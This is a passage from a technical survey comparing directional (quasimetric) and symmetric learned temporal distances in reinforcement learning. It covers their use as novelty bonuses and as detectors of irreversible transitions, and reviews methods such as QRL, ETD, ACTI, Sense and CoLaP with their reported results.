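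The MountainCar experiment shows the effect in a trained network. The recordings came from a random driver, and the distances from contrastive learning mostly resembled that driver's. They missed the boundaries between states from which a good driver could reach the goal quickly and states from which it couldn't. On the nine goals, contrastive learning scored 53.8, with large variation between runs, and QRL scored 85.6. Giving the contrastive method a quasimetric network raised its score to 72.3. The triangle inequality therefore helps, but it isn't enough to recover the best policy from one agent's behaviour.

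In its ideal form, QRL needs only one recorded backward step at each point in the corridor to find the return distance of 1. TMD finds the same distance by estimating what happens after the action "step back", regardless of what the agent usually did. Both methods need the recorded behaviour to include that action.

If a designer wants to know whether a deployed agent with a fixed policy will return on its own, the relevant distance is the one under that policy.

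### When the way back depends on luck

Shortest paths can lead to the opposite error, underestimating the return distance, as on the slippery ramp. Suppose a fallen agent has a 1% chance of recovering at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Once the data contain a single recovery, QRL's ideal solution gives a return distance of 1, as if recovery always worked, although it takes 1/0.01 = 100 steps on average.

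For the successor distance with γ = 0.99, the agent either recovers on the next step or is back in the same position one step later:

$$X = 0.99\,(0.01 + 0.99X), \qquad X = \frac{0.0099}{0.0199} \approx 0.4975.$$

The negative logarithm of X is about 0.698, and dividing it by 0.01005 gives about 69 certain steps. The result is below 100 because discounting gives more weight to early recoveries.

The QRL estimate also depends on when the first success is recorded. The ideal return distance stays at the cap until then and falls to 1 afterwards, so it is never near 100. The chance of at least one success in 100 recorded attempts is 63%.

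Chowdhury and colleagues' planner averages over eight imagined futures, but this accounts for chance only within the planned steps. After that, the score relies on the learned shortest path. If the data contain a one-step recovery from the ice, a fall adds at most one step to the distance to any goal, just as it does under a symmetric distance. Their recordings contain no recoveries, so their experiments don't test this case.

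The successor distance can also fail to distinguish slow recovery from a risk of never recovering. Suppose the fallen agent has a 50% chance of recovering on the next step and otherwise stays stuck forever. Then X = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the successor distance is about 0.703, or 70 certain steps. This is almost the same as for the slow but certain recovery, even though half of all falls are permanent here and the mean wait is infinite.

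A γ closer to 1 separates the two cases. At γ = 0.999, the slow recovery corresponds to 95 certain steps and the coin flip to 694. But the network then has to learn from events much further in the future, which are harder to estimate from short recordings.

### Choosing an objective

The table compares the ideal return distances in certain steps, with γ = 0.99. It assumes that the data contain every possible step.

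| Way back | Shortest recorded path | Successor distance, recorded policy | Successor distance, best policy | Mean time, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, agent rarely steps back | 1 | 220 | 1 | 1 |
| Staircase, agent moves at random | 10 | 78 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% chance at every step | 1 | 69 | 69 | 100 |
| 50% chance once, then never | 1 | 70 | 70 | ∞ |
| None | cap | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

QRL is the natural choice when actions have predictable results and the recordings cover many short pieces of behaviour. It works well even when the recorded behaviour is poor, and it gives a distance in steps, which a designer can compare with a time limit. It is a dangerous choice for a safety check when recovery depends on chance.

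The successor distance of the best policy, which TMD is designed to learn, accounts for both the recorded agent's habits and chance in the environment. A designer who cares about permanent failure should set γ high or estimate the probability of recovery separately. A plain contrastive distance such as Sense's is the simplest option, and it works when the recorded agent moves freely enough that a return it never makes is probably impossible.

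None of these objectives can recover a return path that is missing from the data. They differ only in how much of that path the data must contain.

### Splitting the cost into a potential and a remainder

Hossain and Roy (2025), in *QPRL*, take a different approach and add a safety check during learning. Quasi-Potential Reinforcement Learning (QPRL) writes the cost of a trip as

$$d(s \to g) = \Phi(g) - \Phi(s) + \Psi(s \to g).$$

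The potential Φ assigns one number to each state, like height on a hill, and Ψ is the remainder of the distance. If the distance is 5 uphill and 1 downhill, a potential difference of 2 and a remainder of 3 in each direction reproduce both values. Sense's formula has the same form, but its remainder is the same in both directions. QPRL's remainder can depend on direction, so QPRL can also represent the one-way ring, which heights alone cannot. Hossain and Roy describe the remainder as an extra penalty for steps such as dropping off a ledge.

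The safety check penalizes the policy if an action is likely to raise the potential by more than a small ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] \le \Phi(s) + \varepsilon.$$

Hossain and Roy report that QPRL had about a quarter as many irreversible violations as the methods they compared it with. On a grid where moving up costs 2 and moving down costs 0.5, they report that QPRL succeeded in 92.5% of attempts and QRL in 87.3%.

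The formulas don't make clear why the check should prevent a fall. If Φ behaves like height, stepping off a ledge lowers it, so the check allows the step but restricts climbs. If Ψ captures the difficulty of returning instead, the check doesn't detect it. The split between Φ and Ψ is also not unique, because adding any function of the state to Φ and adjusting Ψ to match leaves every distance unchanged. Whether the check flags a given step therefore depends on which split training happens to find.

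The theoretical comparison is also weaker than it looks. Hossain and Roy prove that QPRL's total regret, its accumulated loss relative to the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, and they contrast this with a bound linear in T for earlier methods. But any method with bounded loss per step satisfies the linear bound, even if it never learns anything. QPRL does contribute a way to act on directional costs while the agent is still learning, which neither QRL's objective nor a contrastive loss includes.

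## Whether direction improves novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus needs only the distance from a remembered state to the current one. The agent has just made that trip, so the distance is finite even if there is no way back. A directional network could still help, because a symmetric one has to assign the same distance to the trip out and the trip back. The most direct test so far found almost no difference between the two kinds of network.

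### A graded distance as the bonus

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, replaced the within-k-steps comparator of episodic curiosity with a learned successor distance. Their method, ETD, trains the distance on the agent's recent episodes while the agent is still learning its task. It uses the one-step training of Myers and colleagues, with the score c(y) − d(x → y). Here d is a metric residual network, and c, the potential, is a second network that outputs one number per state. The bonus uses only d, and is the distance from the nearest remembered state:

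$$b(s_t) = \min_{k < t} d(s_k \to s_t).$$

The memory holds every earlier state of the episode. Jiang and colleagues found that the minimum distance worked better than the 10th percentile, the tenth-smallest distance or the average of the ten smallest. The minimum gives a revisited state a bonus of zero, which discourages the agent from going back. Savinov and colleagues had preferred a percentile to the single best match for their comparator, because one false match could cancel a bonus.

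A within-k-steps comparator outputs roughly 0 for every pair that is well over k steps apart, so with k = 5 its output is about the same for 30 steps as for 100. The successor distance keeps growing with the number of steps. For an agent that always takes the direct route, with γ = 0.99, it is about 0.3 for 30 steps and 1.0 for 100.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a spiral maze on a 17 × 17 grid. They trained three measures on 100 random trajectories of 50 steps and coloured each square by its estimated distance from one reference square. The straight-line distance between embeddings from a network that predicts the agent's actions changed unevenly along the spiral. The episodic-curiosity comparator picked out the squares near the reference but barely distinguished the rest from one another. ETD's distance rose steadily along the spiral and closely matched the true distances. Because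 no trajectory is longer than 50 steps, the network can only estimate longer distances by combining what it learned from shorter trips.

The maze shows that ETD learns a better distance, but the bonus makes little direct use of that distance's accuracy over long trips. The memory includes the state the agent has just left, which is one step away. If d were the exact fewest-steps distance, the bonus would therefore be 1 in every new state and 0 in every old one, and the distances for longer trips would not affect it.

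The actual bonus varies more because the successor distance depends on the agent's current policy. If the agent makes a certain move with probability p and otherwise never reaches the new state, the distance across that move is log(1/γ) + log(1/p). With γ = 0.99, this is 0.01 for a move the agent always makes and 4.6 for one it makes one time in a hundred. Unless another remembered state is closer, the agent gets a larger bonus for rare moves, and the bonus shrinks as those moves become more common.

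### Results in grid worlds and from camera images

Jiang and colleagues tested ETD in worlds with a new layout in every episode. All methods used PPO as the learning algorithm.

- **MiniGrid.** ETD did best across eight difficult tasks, averaged over five seeds. In the hardest, ObstructedMaze-Full, the agent has to find keys hidden in boxes and move balls that block locked doors. ETD came close to the best possible reward within 20 million steps. It was about twice as sample-efficient as NovelD, the strongest alternative, which gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in an episode.
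- **Noisy MiniGrid.** In four of these tasks, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the observations. No two observations were then identical, so every state looked like a first visit to NovelD, which failed completely. ETD stayed ahead of E3B and DEIR, two methods that compare states by similarity and still worked reasonably well.
- **Crafter.** This is a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as finding water and building tools. The agent learns from images of 64 × 64 pixels and has one million steps.
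- **MiniWorld.** The agent explores a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view, in three maze sizes. It starts at the opposite end from the goal and gets no reward if it runs out of time.

In Crafter and MiniWorld, ETD matched or beat DEIR, NovelD and PPO without a bonus.

Jiang and colleagues tuned the competing methods too, but they refined ETD's settings on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, two of the tasks they report, so ETD's lead there may somewhat overstate its advantage. Episodic curiosity also did fairly well in their MiniGrid tests, which suggests that Fu and colleagues had trouble with it because of how they adapted it, not because of the method itself.

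These results support using a graded temporal distance as a bonus, but they don't show that direction helps, because the competing methods differ from ETD in many other ways.

### Removing the asymmetric part

Jiang and colleagues tested direction separately by removing the one-way term from the metric residual network, leaving only the symmetric straight-line distance between embeddings. The agent performed almost identically without the term. They attribute this to their environments, where most transitions are closer to symmetric than asymmetric, and kept the directional version as the default because it is more general.

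*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* makes the comparison on two MiniGrid tasks, DoorKey-16x16 and ObstructedMaze-1Q. It reports the number of seeds for its main results but not for this comparison.

DoorKey is a weak test of any change to the distance. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the temporal distance with straight-line distances computed from two other kinds of embeddings, performance did not change significantly in DoorKey either, but it clearly dropped in ObstructedMaze-1Q. The evidence that direction is unnecessary therefore comes mainly from one task.

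A further comparison supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues trained four versions of the score in ObstructedMaze-1Q and in a spiral maze with randomly coloured walls. In their conference slides, Jiang and colleagues rank the versions as follows:

| Version | Depends on direction | Has a potential | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric residual network with potential (ETD) | yes | yes | 1 |
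| Metric residual network alone | yes | no | 2, tied |
| Straight-line distance | no | no | 2, tied |
| Cosine similarity | no | no | 4 |

A directional distance did no better than the straight-line distance, but adding the potential helped. With the potential, the score can reflect how common a state is without the distance having to encode it.

### Why the test leaves one-way worlds open

Most moves in these tasks are easy to undo. A MiniGrid agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. To undo a step forward, it turns twice, steps forward and turns twice more, so the return distance is 5. Unlocking a door and opening a box are permanent, but an episode contains only a few such steps.

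The method also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, since Jiang and colleagues note that the successor distance can otherwise be infinite. This assumption rules out irreversible steps, such as the drop in the ledge world without stairs.

In a world with many drops, a symmetric network could distort the bonus. In the ledge world with stairs, for example, the drop from B to C takes 1 step and the return takes 10. A symmetric network must fit both distances with one number. Pairs in which C soon follows B lower that number, and the scarcity of quick returns raises it. Minimizing squared error with equal weight on both directions would give the average, 5.5. The contrastive loss weights pairs differently, so the value would not be exactly 5.5, but it would probably be above 1.

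The agent would then get a larger bonus for the drop than for an ordinary step to a new state, and the bonus would grow the harder it was to get back. A symmetric bonus could attract an agent to steps it can't undo. A directional bonus would not add this extra reward, although it would still reward the drop for reaching a new place. The two MiniGrid tasks contain too few one-way steps to show whether this happens.

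A better test would use a world with many one-way steps and compare two networks that differ only in the one-way term. It should measure both how often each agent takes an irreversible step and how much reward it collects, because two agents could earn the same reward even if one got stuck more often.

### Exploration bonuses from 2026

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) question the need for a quasimetric network. Their method, C-TeC, has no episodic memory. One network embeds the current state and action, another embeds a later state from the same recording, and the reward is the distance between the two embeddings. The reward is large when later states are hard to predict from the current state and action.

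Mohamed and colleagues built C-TeC on top of ETD's code and compared the two methods without any task reward. They explored about equally well when controlling a four-legged robot in a maze. C-TeC did much better in Crafter and better with a simulated humanoid, though its humanoid results varied more. ETD did better with a robot arm that moves a cube between bins. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that effective exploration doesn't require a quasimetric architecture. However, they chose the best of several C-TeC configurations but used the published settings for ETD, which may have favoured C-TeC.

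The comparison provides little evidence about direction, because the two rewards measure different things. ETD's reward depends on how far the agent has come from its past states, while C-TeC's depends on how hard the agent's future is to predict. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the gap in Crafter. C-TeC can also represent direction, since its two networks treat the earlier and later states differently, but unlike ETD it does not guarantee the triangle inequality.

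In Mohamed and colleagues' humanoid maze experiments, the C-TeC agent learned to jump over the wall and escape, which no other method they tested did. This counts as successful exploration, but the reward would not have discouraged the jump even if the agent had been unable to get back in.

Other researchers have adopted ETD's bonus for teams of agents. In *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), each agent has its own learned distance and gets a bonus equal to the smallest distance from its past states to its current one. This avoids learning a single distance over every combination of the agents' states. Neither bonus depends on the distance from the current state back to past ones.

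### Comparing forward and backward predictions

A study of anomaly detection provides a more tightly controlled test of direction, though for a different task. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to detect when a trained agent's sensors, motors or surroundings stop behaving normally. Their detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state from the next state and the same action. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit:

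$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

It then measures how far this value is from its normal level at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues expected the subtraction to cancel transitions that are hard to predict in both directions, leaving the truly unusual ones.

They tested the detector in six simulated environments with ten trained policies each. The main tests covered four faults: noisy sensors, missing sensor values, a sudden shift in the observations and a stuck motor. ACTI ranked first among 15 detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.958. The AUROC is the probability that a faulty step gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

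Mittag and colleagues also ran a version with only the forward network, keeping the network size, calibration and averaging the same. The table shows ACTI's result minus that of the forward-only version.

| Measure | Difference | 95% interval | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 | no significant difference |
| AUPRC, a measure of alarm precision | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | forward-only |
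| False-alarm rate when catching 95% of faulty steps | +0.006 | 0.000 to 0.011 | no significant difference |
| Delay before the alarm, in steps | +2.2 | 1.4 to 3.2 | forward-only |

The backward network alone also did about as well as ACTI. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the calibration may already account for part of the shared prediction difficulty, and that the two networks' errors may be correlated because they train on the same transitions. They recommend the forward-only version, and note that they would have wrongly credited ACTI's high ranking to the contrast between directions if they had not compared it with a single network.

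In a test on the game Breakout, the sign of the contrast carried almost no information. The signed value gave an AUROC of 0.491 and reversing the sign gave 0.548, both close to chance. The size of the deviation from normal gave 0.922.

ACTI's result is about anomaly detection, so it doesn't settle whether a directional distance helps exploration. An unfamiliar room where every action works normally should get a high novelty bonus but a low anomaly score, and a familiar room with a stuck motor should get the reverse.

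ACTI's backward network does not estimate the return distance either. In the ledge example, it can correctly infer that an agent at C came from B, because the drop is the only move that fits. The backward prediction is then as accurate as possible, even if the agent cannot get back up.

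## Whether direction improves the detection of irreversible steps

A symmetric distance cannot represent a one-way step, but it could still help detect such steps if they happened to get large distances for some other reason. Two experiments from November 2026 test how much a directional distance adds by also running each method with a symmetric one. Hu ranks individual transitions by their return distance, and Chowdhury and colleagues use a learned distance to choose plans.

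### Ranking transitions by return distance

Hu tested Sense in four small worlds, which the program sees as images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each has five actions and one kind of irreversible event:

- **Cup.** A light push slides a cup a short way along a table. A hard push slides it twice as far but tips it over 80% of the time, and no action has any effect on a tipped cup.
- **Cliff.** The agent walks on a 6 × 6 grid with seven cliff cells. If it enters one, it can't move again.
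- **Sokoban.** The agent pushes one box around a 6 × 6 grid. Away from the walls, the agent can push the box to any of the 36 cells. Once the box touches a wall, it can only slide along that wall's six cells, and in a corner it can't move at all. Hu counts a push as irreversible if it reduces the number of cells the box can reach.
- **Pendulum.** The agent applies force to a pole to keep it up. Once the pole leans more than 1 radian, it falls and stays down.

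The training data for each world are 50,000 transitions from a policy that picks actions at random, with no labels for the irreversible events. After training, Hu ranks every transition that changed the state by its return distance and checks the ranking against the labels.

The danger AUC is the AUROC from the anomaly tests, applied to return distances. It is the probability that a randomly chosen irreversible transition has a larger return distance than a randomly chosen other transition. Suppose two irreversible transitions have return distances of 9 and 4, and three ordinary ones have 1, 2 and 5. The irreversible transition has the larger distance in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that irreversible transitions tend to rank as safer than the others.

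For the symmetric version, Hu replaced the directional distance with the L1 distance between embeddings, which removes only the height term, and kept everything else the same. The table gives means over three seeds. The last two columns come from a planning test described below.

| World | AUC, symmetric | AUC, directional | Trials ending irreversibly, symmetric | Trials ending irreversibly, directional |
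|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.79 | 1.00 | 33% | 0% |
| Cliff | 0.86 | 1.00 | 7% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.43 | 0.95 | 20% | 22% |

The AUC rose in every world, by much more than it varied between seeds. Sokoban is the most informative case because nothing in the image marks a stuck box, and even an ordinary push takes several moves to undo. In open space, the agent needs four moves to walk round the box, one to push it back and four to return to where it started. The directional distance therefore separated nine-step returns from impossible ones.

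The AUC measures only how well the scores rank steps, and a working detector also needs a threshold. If the scores of reversible and irreversible steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 allows a threshold that catches 88% of irreversible steps and wrongly flags 12% of reversible ones. If one step in a hundred is irreversible, only about 7% of the alarms would then be correct.

### How a symmetric distance can beat chance

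The symmetric version reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three of the worlds. One might expect 0.5, because a symmetric distance makes the return distance equal to the forward distance, and the true forward distance of every transition is 1.

One reason is that the training pairs, like the symmetric labels in episodic curiosity, contain weak evidence of a drop. States on opposite sides of a drop occur in only one order, so they form positive examples less often, and training leaves them further apart. This evidence is as unreliable as it was in episodic curiosity, because a two-way passage that the agent has used in only one direction produces the same pattern.

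The size of the visible change probably helps too. Every irreversible transition in Sokoban is a push, which moves two objects, while a walking step moves only one. A distance that measured only the change in the image would rank pushes above walking steps and so detect irreversible transitions better than chance.

One of Hu's baselines supports this explanation. It trains the encoder to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself and scores transitions by the straight-line distance between embeddings. Its AUC was 0.92 in Cup, 0.92 in Cliff and 0.97 in Sokoban, higher than the symmetric version of Sense in all three, but it was 0.05 in Pendulum. Reversing the Pendulum ranking would give 0.95, the same as the directional distance, but a designer would need labels to know to reverse it. A high AUC in one world is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned reversibility. Only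 the directional distance ranked the transitions well in all four worlds.

### Planning with a round-trip score

Hu's planner scores a predicted state by the round-trip distance between that state and the goal. In Sense, the height terms for the two directions cancel, leaving the L1 distance. Both versions therefore plan with the same symmetric formula, and direction can affect the plans only through the learned embeddings.

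In the planning test, the goal is a state that the agent could reach in up to 15 random safe steps in Pendulum and up to 40 in Cup. At every step, the planner predicts the three states that each sequence of three actions would produce, adds up their round-trip distances to the goal, and takes the first action of the sequence with the smallest total. In the Cup trials toward the farthest goals, a third ended with a tipped cup when the planner used the symmetric version, compared with none when it used the directional version.

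In Pendulum, direction made no difference, and about a fifth of the trials ended in a fall either way. One possible reason is that a fall can become unavoidable before it happens. If the pole leans 0.8 radians and is still moving outwards at 1.5 radians per second, the strongest opposing force needs at least 0.38 radians to stop it, but only 0.2 radians remain before it falls. A planner that looks three steps ahead may enter such a state before any of its predictions contain a fall.

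Hu also removed the search, so at each step the agent took the action whose predicted result was closest to the goal. The test used goals in Cliff for which the direct route crosses the cliff. With Sense, the agent reached 87% of these goals and never fell. With LeWorldModel, a world model that measures straight-line distances between embeddings, it reached none and fell in 64% of runs.

This test did not include the symmetric version of Sense, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from direction. The earlier planning test suggests that most of the gain came from learning from the order of events. In Cliff, the three baselines failed in 41–76% of trials toward the farthest goals, mostly by falling. The symmetric version of Sense fell in only 7% of trials toward the same goals, and adding direction eliminated the remaining falls.

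LeWorldModel is also a weak baseline at long range for reasons unrelated to irreversibility. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that its distances are informative only near the goal. In TwoRoom, where a point agent walks through a doorway and can undo every move, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 91% to 27% as the goal moved from 25 to 75 steps away. Using a different symmetric distance, the shortest path through a graph of neighbouring embeddings, kept success at or above 94.6%. A directional method may therefore beat LeWorldModel because its distance is better in general rather than because it is directional. This could also explain Hu's result in TwoRoom, where Sense reached 100% of the goals and LeWorldModel 91%.

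### Four distances for the same imagined futures

Chowdhury and colleagues built their planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), on top of an unchanged LeWorldModel. They compared four ways to score CoLaP's plans on four tasks. In TwoRoom-Trap, the agent can fall through ice, and in TwoRoom-Bridge it can fall through a cracked floor at one of two doors. In Reacher-Thin and Reacher-Hazard, a two-link arm can break on a patch at the edge of its reach.

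The risk applies at every step on the hazard, and Chowdhury and colleagues set it so that a typical crossing fails half the time. If a typical crossing takes five steps, each step carries a risk of $1 - 0.5^{1/5}$, or about 13%. An agent that fails freezes and turns dark. With the hazards switched off, a planner that imagines a single future solves at least 99.5% of the test tasks, so nearly every failure comes from the hazard.

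For each candidate plan, CoLaP samples eight possible futures. In this comparison, only the method of scoring them differed:

| Distance used to score the futures | Average success |
|---|---|
| Directional, learned | 88.9% |
| Symmetric, learned | 61.1% |
| Straight-line distance in LeWorldModel | 61.9% |
| TEMPO | 57.8% |

TEMPO comes from *How Long, Not How Close* by Moukheiber, Xue and Chen (2026). As Chowdhury and colleagues describe it, TEMPO trains a network so that the straight-line distance between two frames matches the time between them. For frames up to 75 steps apart, the target is the number of steps divided by 25. If the agent is on the ice in one frame and five steps later has fallen through, the target is 0.2, the same as if it had walked on safely. The planner uses an equal blend of this distance and LeWorldModel's own distance.

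The first two rows of the table give the best test of direction. TEMPO also differs in its training and formula, and Chowdhury and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of it, which omits the updates the original makes while the agent acts. Each task had four seeds of 50 episodes, so a gap of almost 28 points across four tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

They repeated the comparison with 32 futures per plan. The table gives success rates as percentages.

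| Task | Directional | Symmetric | LeWorldModel | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom-Trap | 98.5 | 52.5 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| TwoRoom-Bridge | 76.0 | 78.0 | 56.5 | 75.5 |
| Reacher-Thin | 79.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| Reacher-Hazard | 66.5 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| Average | 80.0 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 55.5 |

The directional distance still led by about 20 points on average, but in TwoRoom-Bridge the symmetric one did better by four episodes out of 200, which is effectively a tie. This is probably because the safe door is close to the cracked one, so the detour is short. A symmetric distance can still add a few steps to the score of a fall, which may be enough to justify that detour.

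In TwoRoom-Trap, by contrast, the learned symmetric distance did much worse than LeWorldModel's own distance. The learned distance may estimate ordinary travel times well enough to make the direct route over the ice more attractive, while assigning too small a distance to the fall.

A directional distance also needs a prediction that includes the fall. LeWorldModel predicts the average of the possible outcomes, and on the ice, the average of crossing and falling resembles neither. The directional distance raised average success from 55.4% to 67.9% with this single prediction and from 61.9% to 88.9% with eight sampled futures.

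Chowdhury and colleagues checked the predictions directly by training a simple classifier to label each predicted embedding as fallen or not. Near a hazard, the share of sampled futures labelled as fallen separated moments before real falls from other moments with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the single prediction. Unlike the learned distance, the classifier needs labelled falls, but the result shows that some of the detection happens in the world model before any distance is applied.

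### Tasks where direction could not help

One of the full study's nine tasks, TwoRoom-Slip, is a control without irreversible events. Random pushes knock the agent off course on 30% of its steps, but it can always walk back. CoLaP succeeded in 100% of episodes, compared with 93.5% for LeWorldModel's own planner and 94.0% for TEMPO. The directional distance therefore did no harm on a task with no irreversible steps to detect. The control would have been more useful if it had included the learned symmetric distance.

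Results on the three manipulation tasks were poor. The table compares CoLaP with the best method that learns a policy directly from the recordings, without planning. It also gives the success of a planner that uses a single predicted future when the hazard is switched off.

| Task | Irreversible event | CoLaP | Best learned policy | One future, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT-Pit | a block falls into a pit | 13.5% | 42.0% | 19.5% |
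| PushT-Pusher | the pusher falls into a pit | 50.5% | 65.5% | 50.5% |
| Cube-Drop | a cube slips into a hole | 0.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

The last column shows that planning fails even without the hazard. In Cube-Drop, LeWorldModel's embedding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and moves the arm to match its position in the goal image. Changing the distance computed on that embedding could not fix this.

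Caution was a disadvantage in PushT-Pit. The safe route first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal image, and a planner that looks only 25 steps ahead, in five blocks of five actions, rarely completes it. LeWorldModel's own planner pushed the block straight across the pit and succeeded 37.5% of the time. A planner that detects a hazard but can't find a way around it may do worse than one that takes the risk.

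CoLaP averaged 66.8% overall. The next best planner, which was the same except that it couldn't change its plan after a new observation, averaged 60.0%. The size of this lead is somewhat uncertain because the paper lists the second planner with eight futures, but its scores on the four hazard tasks above are identical to those of the 32-future run. On those tasks, the eight-future version averaged 88.9% and full CoLaP 91.4%. This doesn't affect the comparison between directional and symmetric distances.

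### Favourable training data

Both experiments included many failures. Cliff has only 36 states, including the cliff cells where the agent may lie after a fall, so the data contain almost 1,400 transitions per state on average. If a way back existed, random actions would almost certainly have found it. In the two Reacher tasks, the arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of training episodes, or roughly 1,500 and 2,200 times in 10,000 episodes. Collecting such data with real robots would be impractical. Chowdhury and colleagues also used the simulator's record of positions to find moments near a hazard, and made those half of the training data for sampling futures.

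The failures were also easy to recognize. A tipped cup spills water on the table, and an agent that falls changes colour and stops moving for good. A network can do well here by learning that no other state can be reached from a frozen one. An irreversible step is harder to detect when the agent can carry on as usual afterwards, as on the ground below the ledge. Of all these tasks, Hu's Sokoban comes closest to that situation.

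Neither experiment included a passage that can be crossed in both directions but is crossed in only one in the recordings. A directional distance is most likely to raise false alarms at such a passage, and a symmetric distance would have an advantage there. Hu used three seeds and calls the experiments small in scale.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained CoLaP on hazards that cause half of all crossings to fail, then varied this share between 25% and 75% without retraining. CoLaP's lead over a planner that predicts only one future grew with the risk, from 7.5 to 23 points in TwoRoom-Trap. They also tested CoLaP with a different world model, and its average over the nine tasks was 63.3%, close to the original 66.8%. They did not repeat the comparison with a symmetric distance in either test.

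### Penalizing one-way steps during learning

Other researchers have compared directional and symmetric distances without measuring detection directly. Steccanella and colleagues checked learned distances against the true ones in CliffWalking and in a grid world where the agent can pick up a key but never put it down. Their full method was more accurate than PlanDist, whether PlanDist used its original symmetric distance or their directional one. They conclude that the improvement depends on the training objective as well as on direction.

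Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, come closer to a safety check. Their agent has two levels, one that picks intermediate goals and one that tries to reach them. As it explores, the method builds a graph of visited states and strengthens the arrow from x to y whenever y follows soon after x. A network C learns to predict the strength of an arrow between any two states. For a step from s to s', the agent then pays the penalty

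$$\alpha \max\big(C(s, s') - C(s', s),\, 0\big),$$

so it loses reward for moves that it has seen more often than their reverse. A similar penalty applies to its choice of intermediate goals.

They added this to four existing learning algorithms, with ten runs each, and compared it with an older method that uses an undirected graph. The table shows final success rates averaged over the four algorithms.

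| Task | Undirected graph | Directed graph | Directed graph with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, U-shaped | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| AntMaze, W-shaped | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| AntPush | 45% | 48% | 52% |
| Pusher | 40% | 47% | 52% |
| AntFall | 46% | 53% | 53% |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot can usually walk back the way it came, and the directed graph did not help. The directed graph did better in the other three tasks, which involve objects to push or a cliff that is much easier to descend than to climb. The older method also uses a different network, so direction may not explain the whole difference.

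The last two columns differ only in the penalty. It helped in AntPush and Pusher, where a misplaced object is hard to put back, but not in AntFall, even though AntFall's cliff is the clearest one-way feature in any of the tasks. In the mazes, it lowered success by about five points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty restricts exploration when most moves are reversible.

The loss in the mazes may come from how the graph grows. An agent that usually walks from the start towards the goal strengthens the arrows in that direction, so the penalty also falls on ordinary progress. Sorstkins and colleagues warn of the same error in precedence-based estimates. The study did not count irreversible events, so it is unclear whether the penalty prevented any or whether the agents in AntPush and Pusher succeeded more often for another reason.

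## Using one directional estimate for both tasks

A directional distance d can measure novelty or detect irreversible steps, depending on which state comes first. Suppose the agent moves from s to s' and its episodic memory holds the states $m_1, \dots, m_n$. Then

$$\text{novelty}(s') = \min_i d(m_i \to s'), \qquad \text{cost of undoing}(s \to s') = d(s' \to s).$$

In the ledge world with stairs, suppose A and B are in memory when the agent drops from B to C. C is two steps from A and one step from B, so its novelty is 1. The return distance from C to B is 10. Without the stairs, the novelty is still 1, but the return distance equals the cap.

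Researchers already use each formula separately. Jiang and colleagues use the novelty as a reward bonus, and Hu ranks transitions by how hard they are to undo. Computing both adds little work, because the agent has already embedded s and s' and the return distance needs only one more comparison.

The two values can change independently. If the agent climbs the stairs, walks to B and drops again, C is already in memory, so its novelty is 0, but the return distance is still 10.

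### A bonus with the states swapped

Swapping the two states in the novelty formula makes the bonus $\min_i d(s' \to m_i)$. When the agent arrives at C, its bonus is then 9, the number of steps up the stairs to A, the nearest remembered state. Without the stairs, the bonus is the cap. If the cap is 50, the agent gets fifty times the bonus for an ordinary new state, which is 1. The bonus falls back to 1 at D, because C is then in memory and one step away, so the large bonus rewards the drop itself and not exploration beyond it.

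This mistake would be easy to miss in a maze where the agent can walk back the way it came, because both versions then give nearly the same bonus. A test world with a single one-way ledge would expose it.

### What each task needs from the distance

The novelty bonus depends mostly on short distances because the memory includes the state the agent has just left. An irreversibility check needs accurate distances up to the longest return path the designer cares about, which may be dozens or hundreds of steps.

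The two tasks differ even more in the data they need. Every pair $(m_i, s')$ in the novelty formula comes from the current episode, in which the agent has just travelled from $m_i$ to $s'$. The return distance needs the pair $(s', s)$, which may not occur in that order in any recording.

Fitting the distance to the agent's current behavior does little harm to a novelty bonus, and Jiang and colleagues train theirs only on recent episodes. An irreversibility check also needs older episodes, because they may contain the only examples of the agent returning to an earlier state.

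Finally, errors in return distance can do more harm than errors in novelty. An agent that overestimates the novelty of a dull corridor wastes some steps there and corrects the estimate with the new data, but it may lose the rest of the episode if it underestimates the return distance of a cliff.

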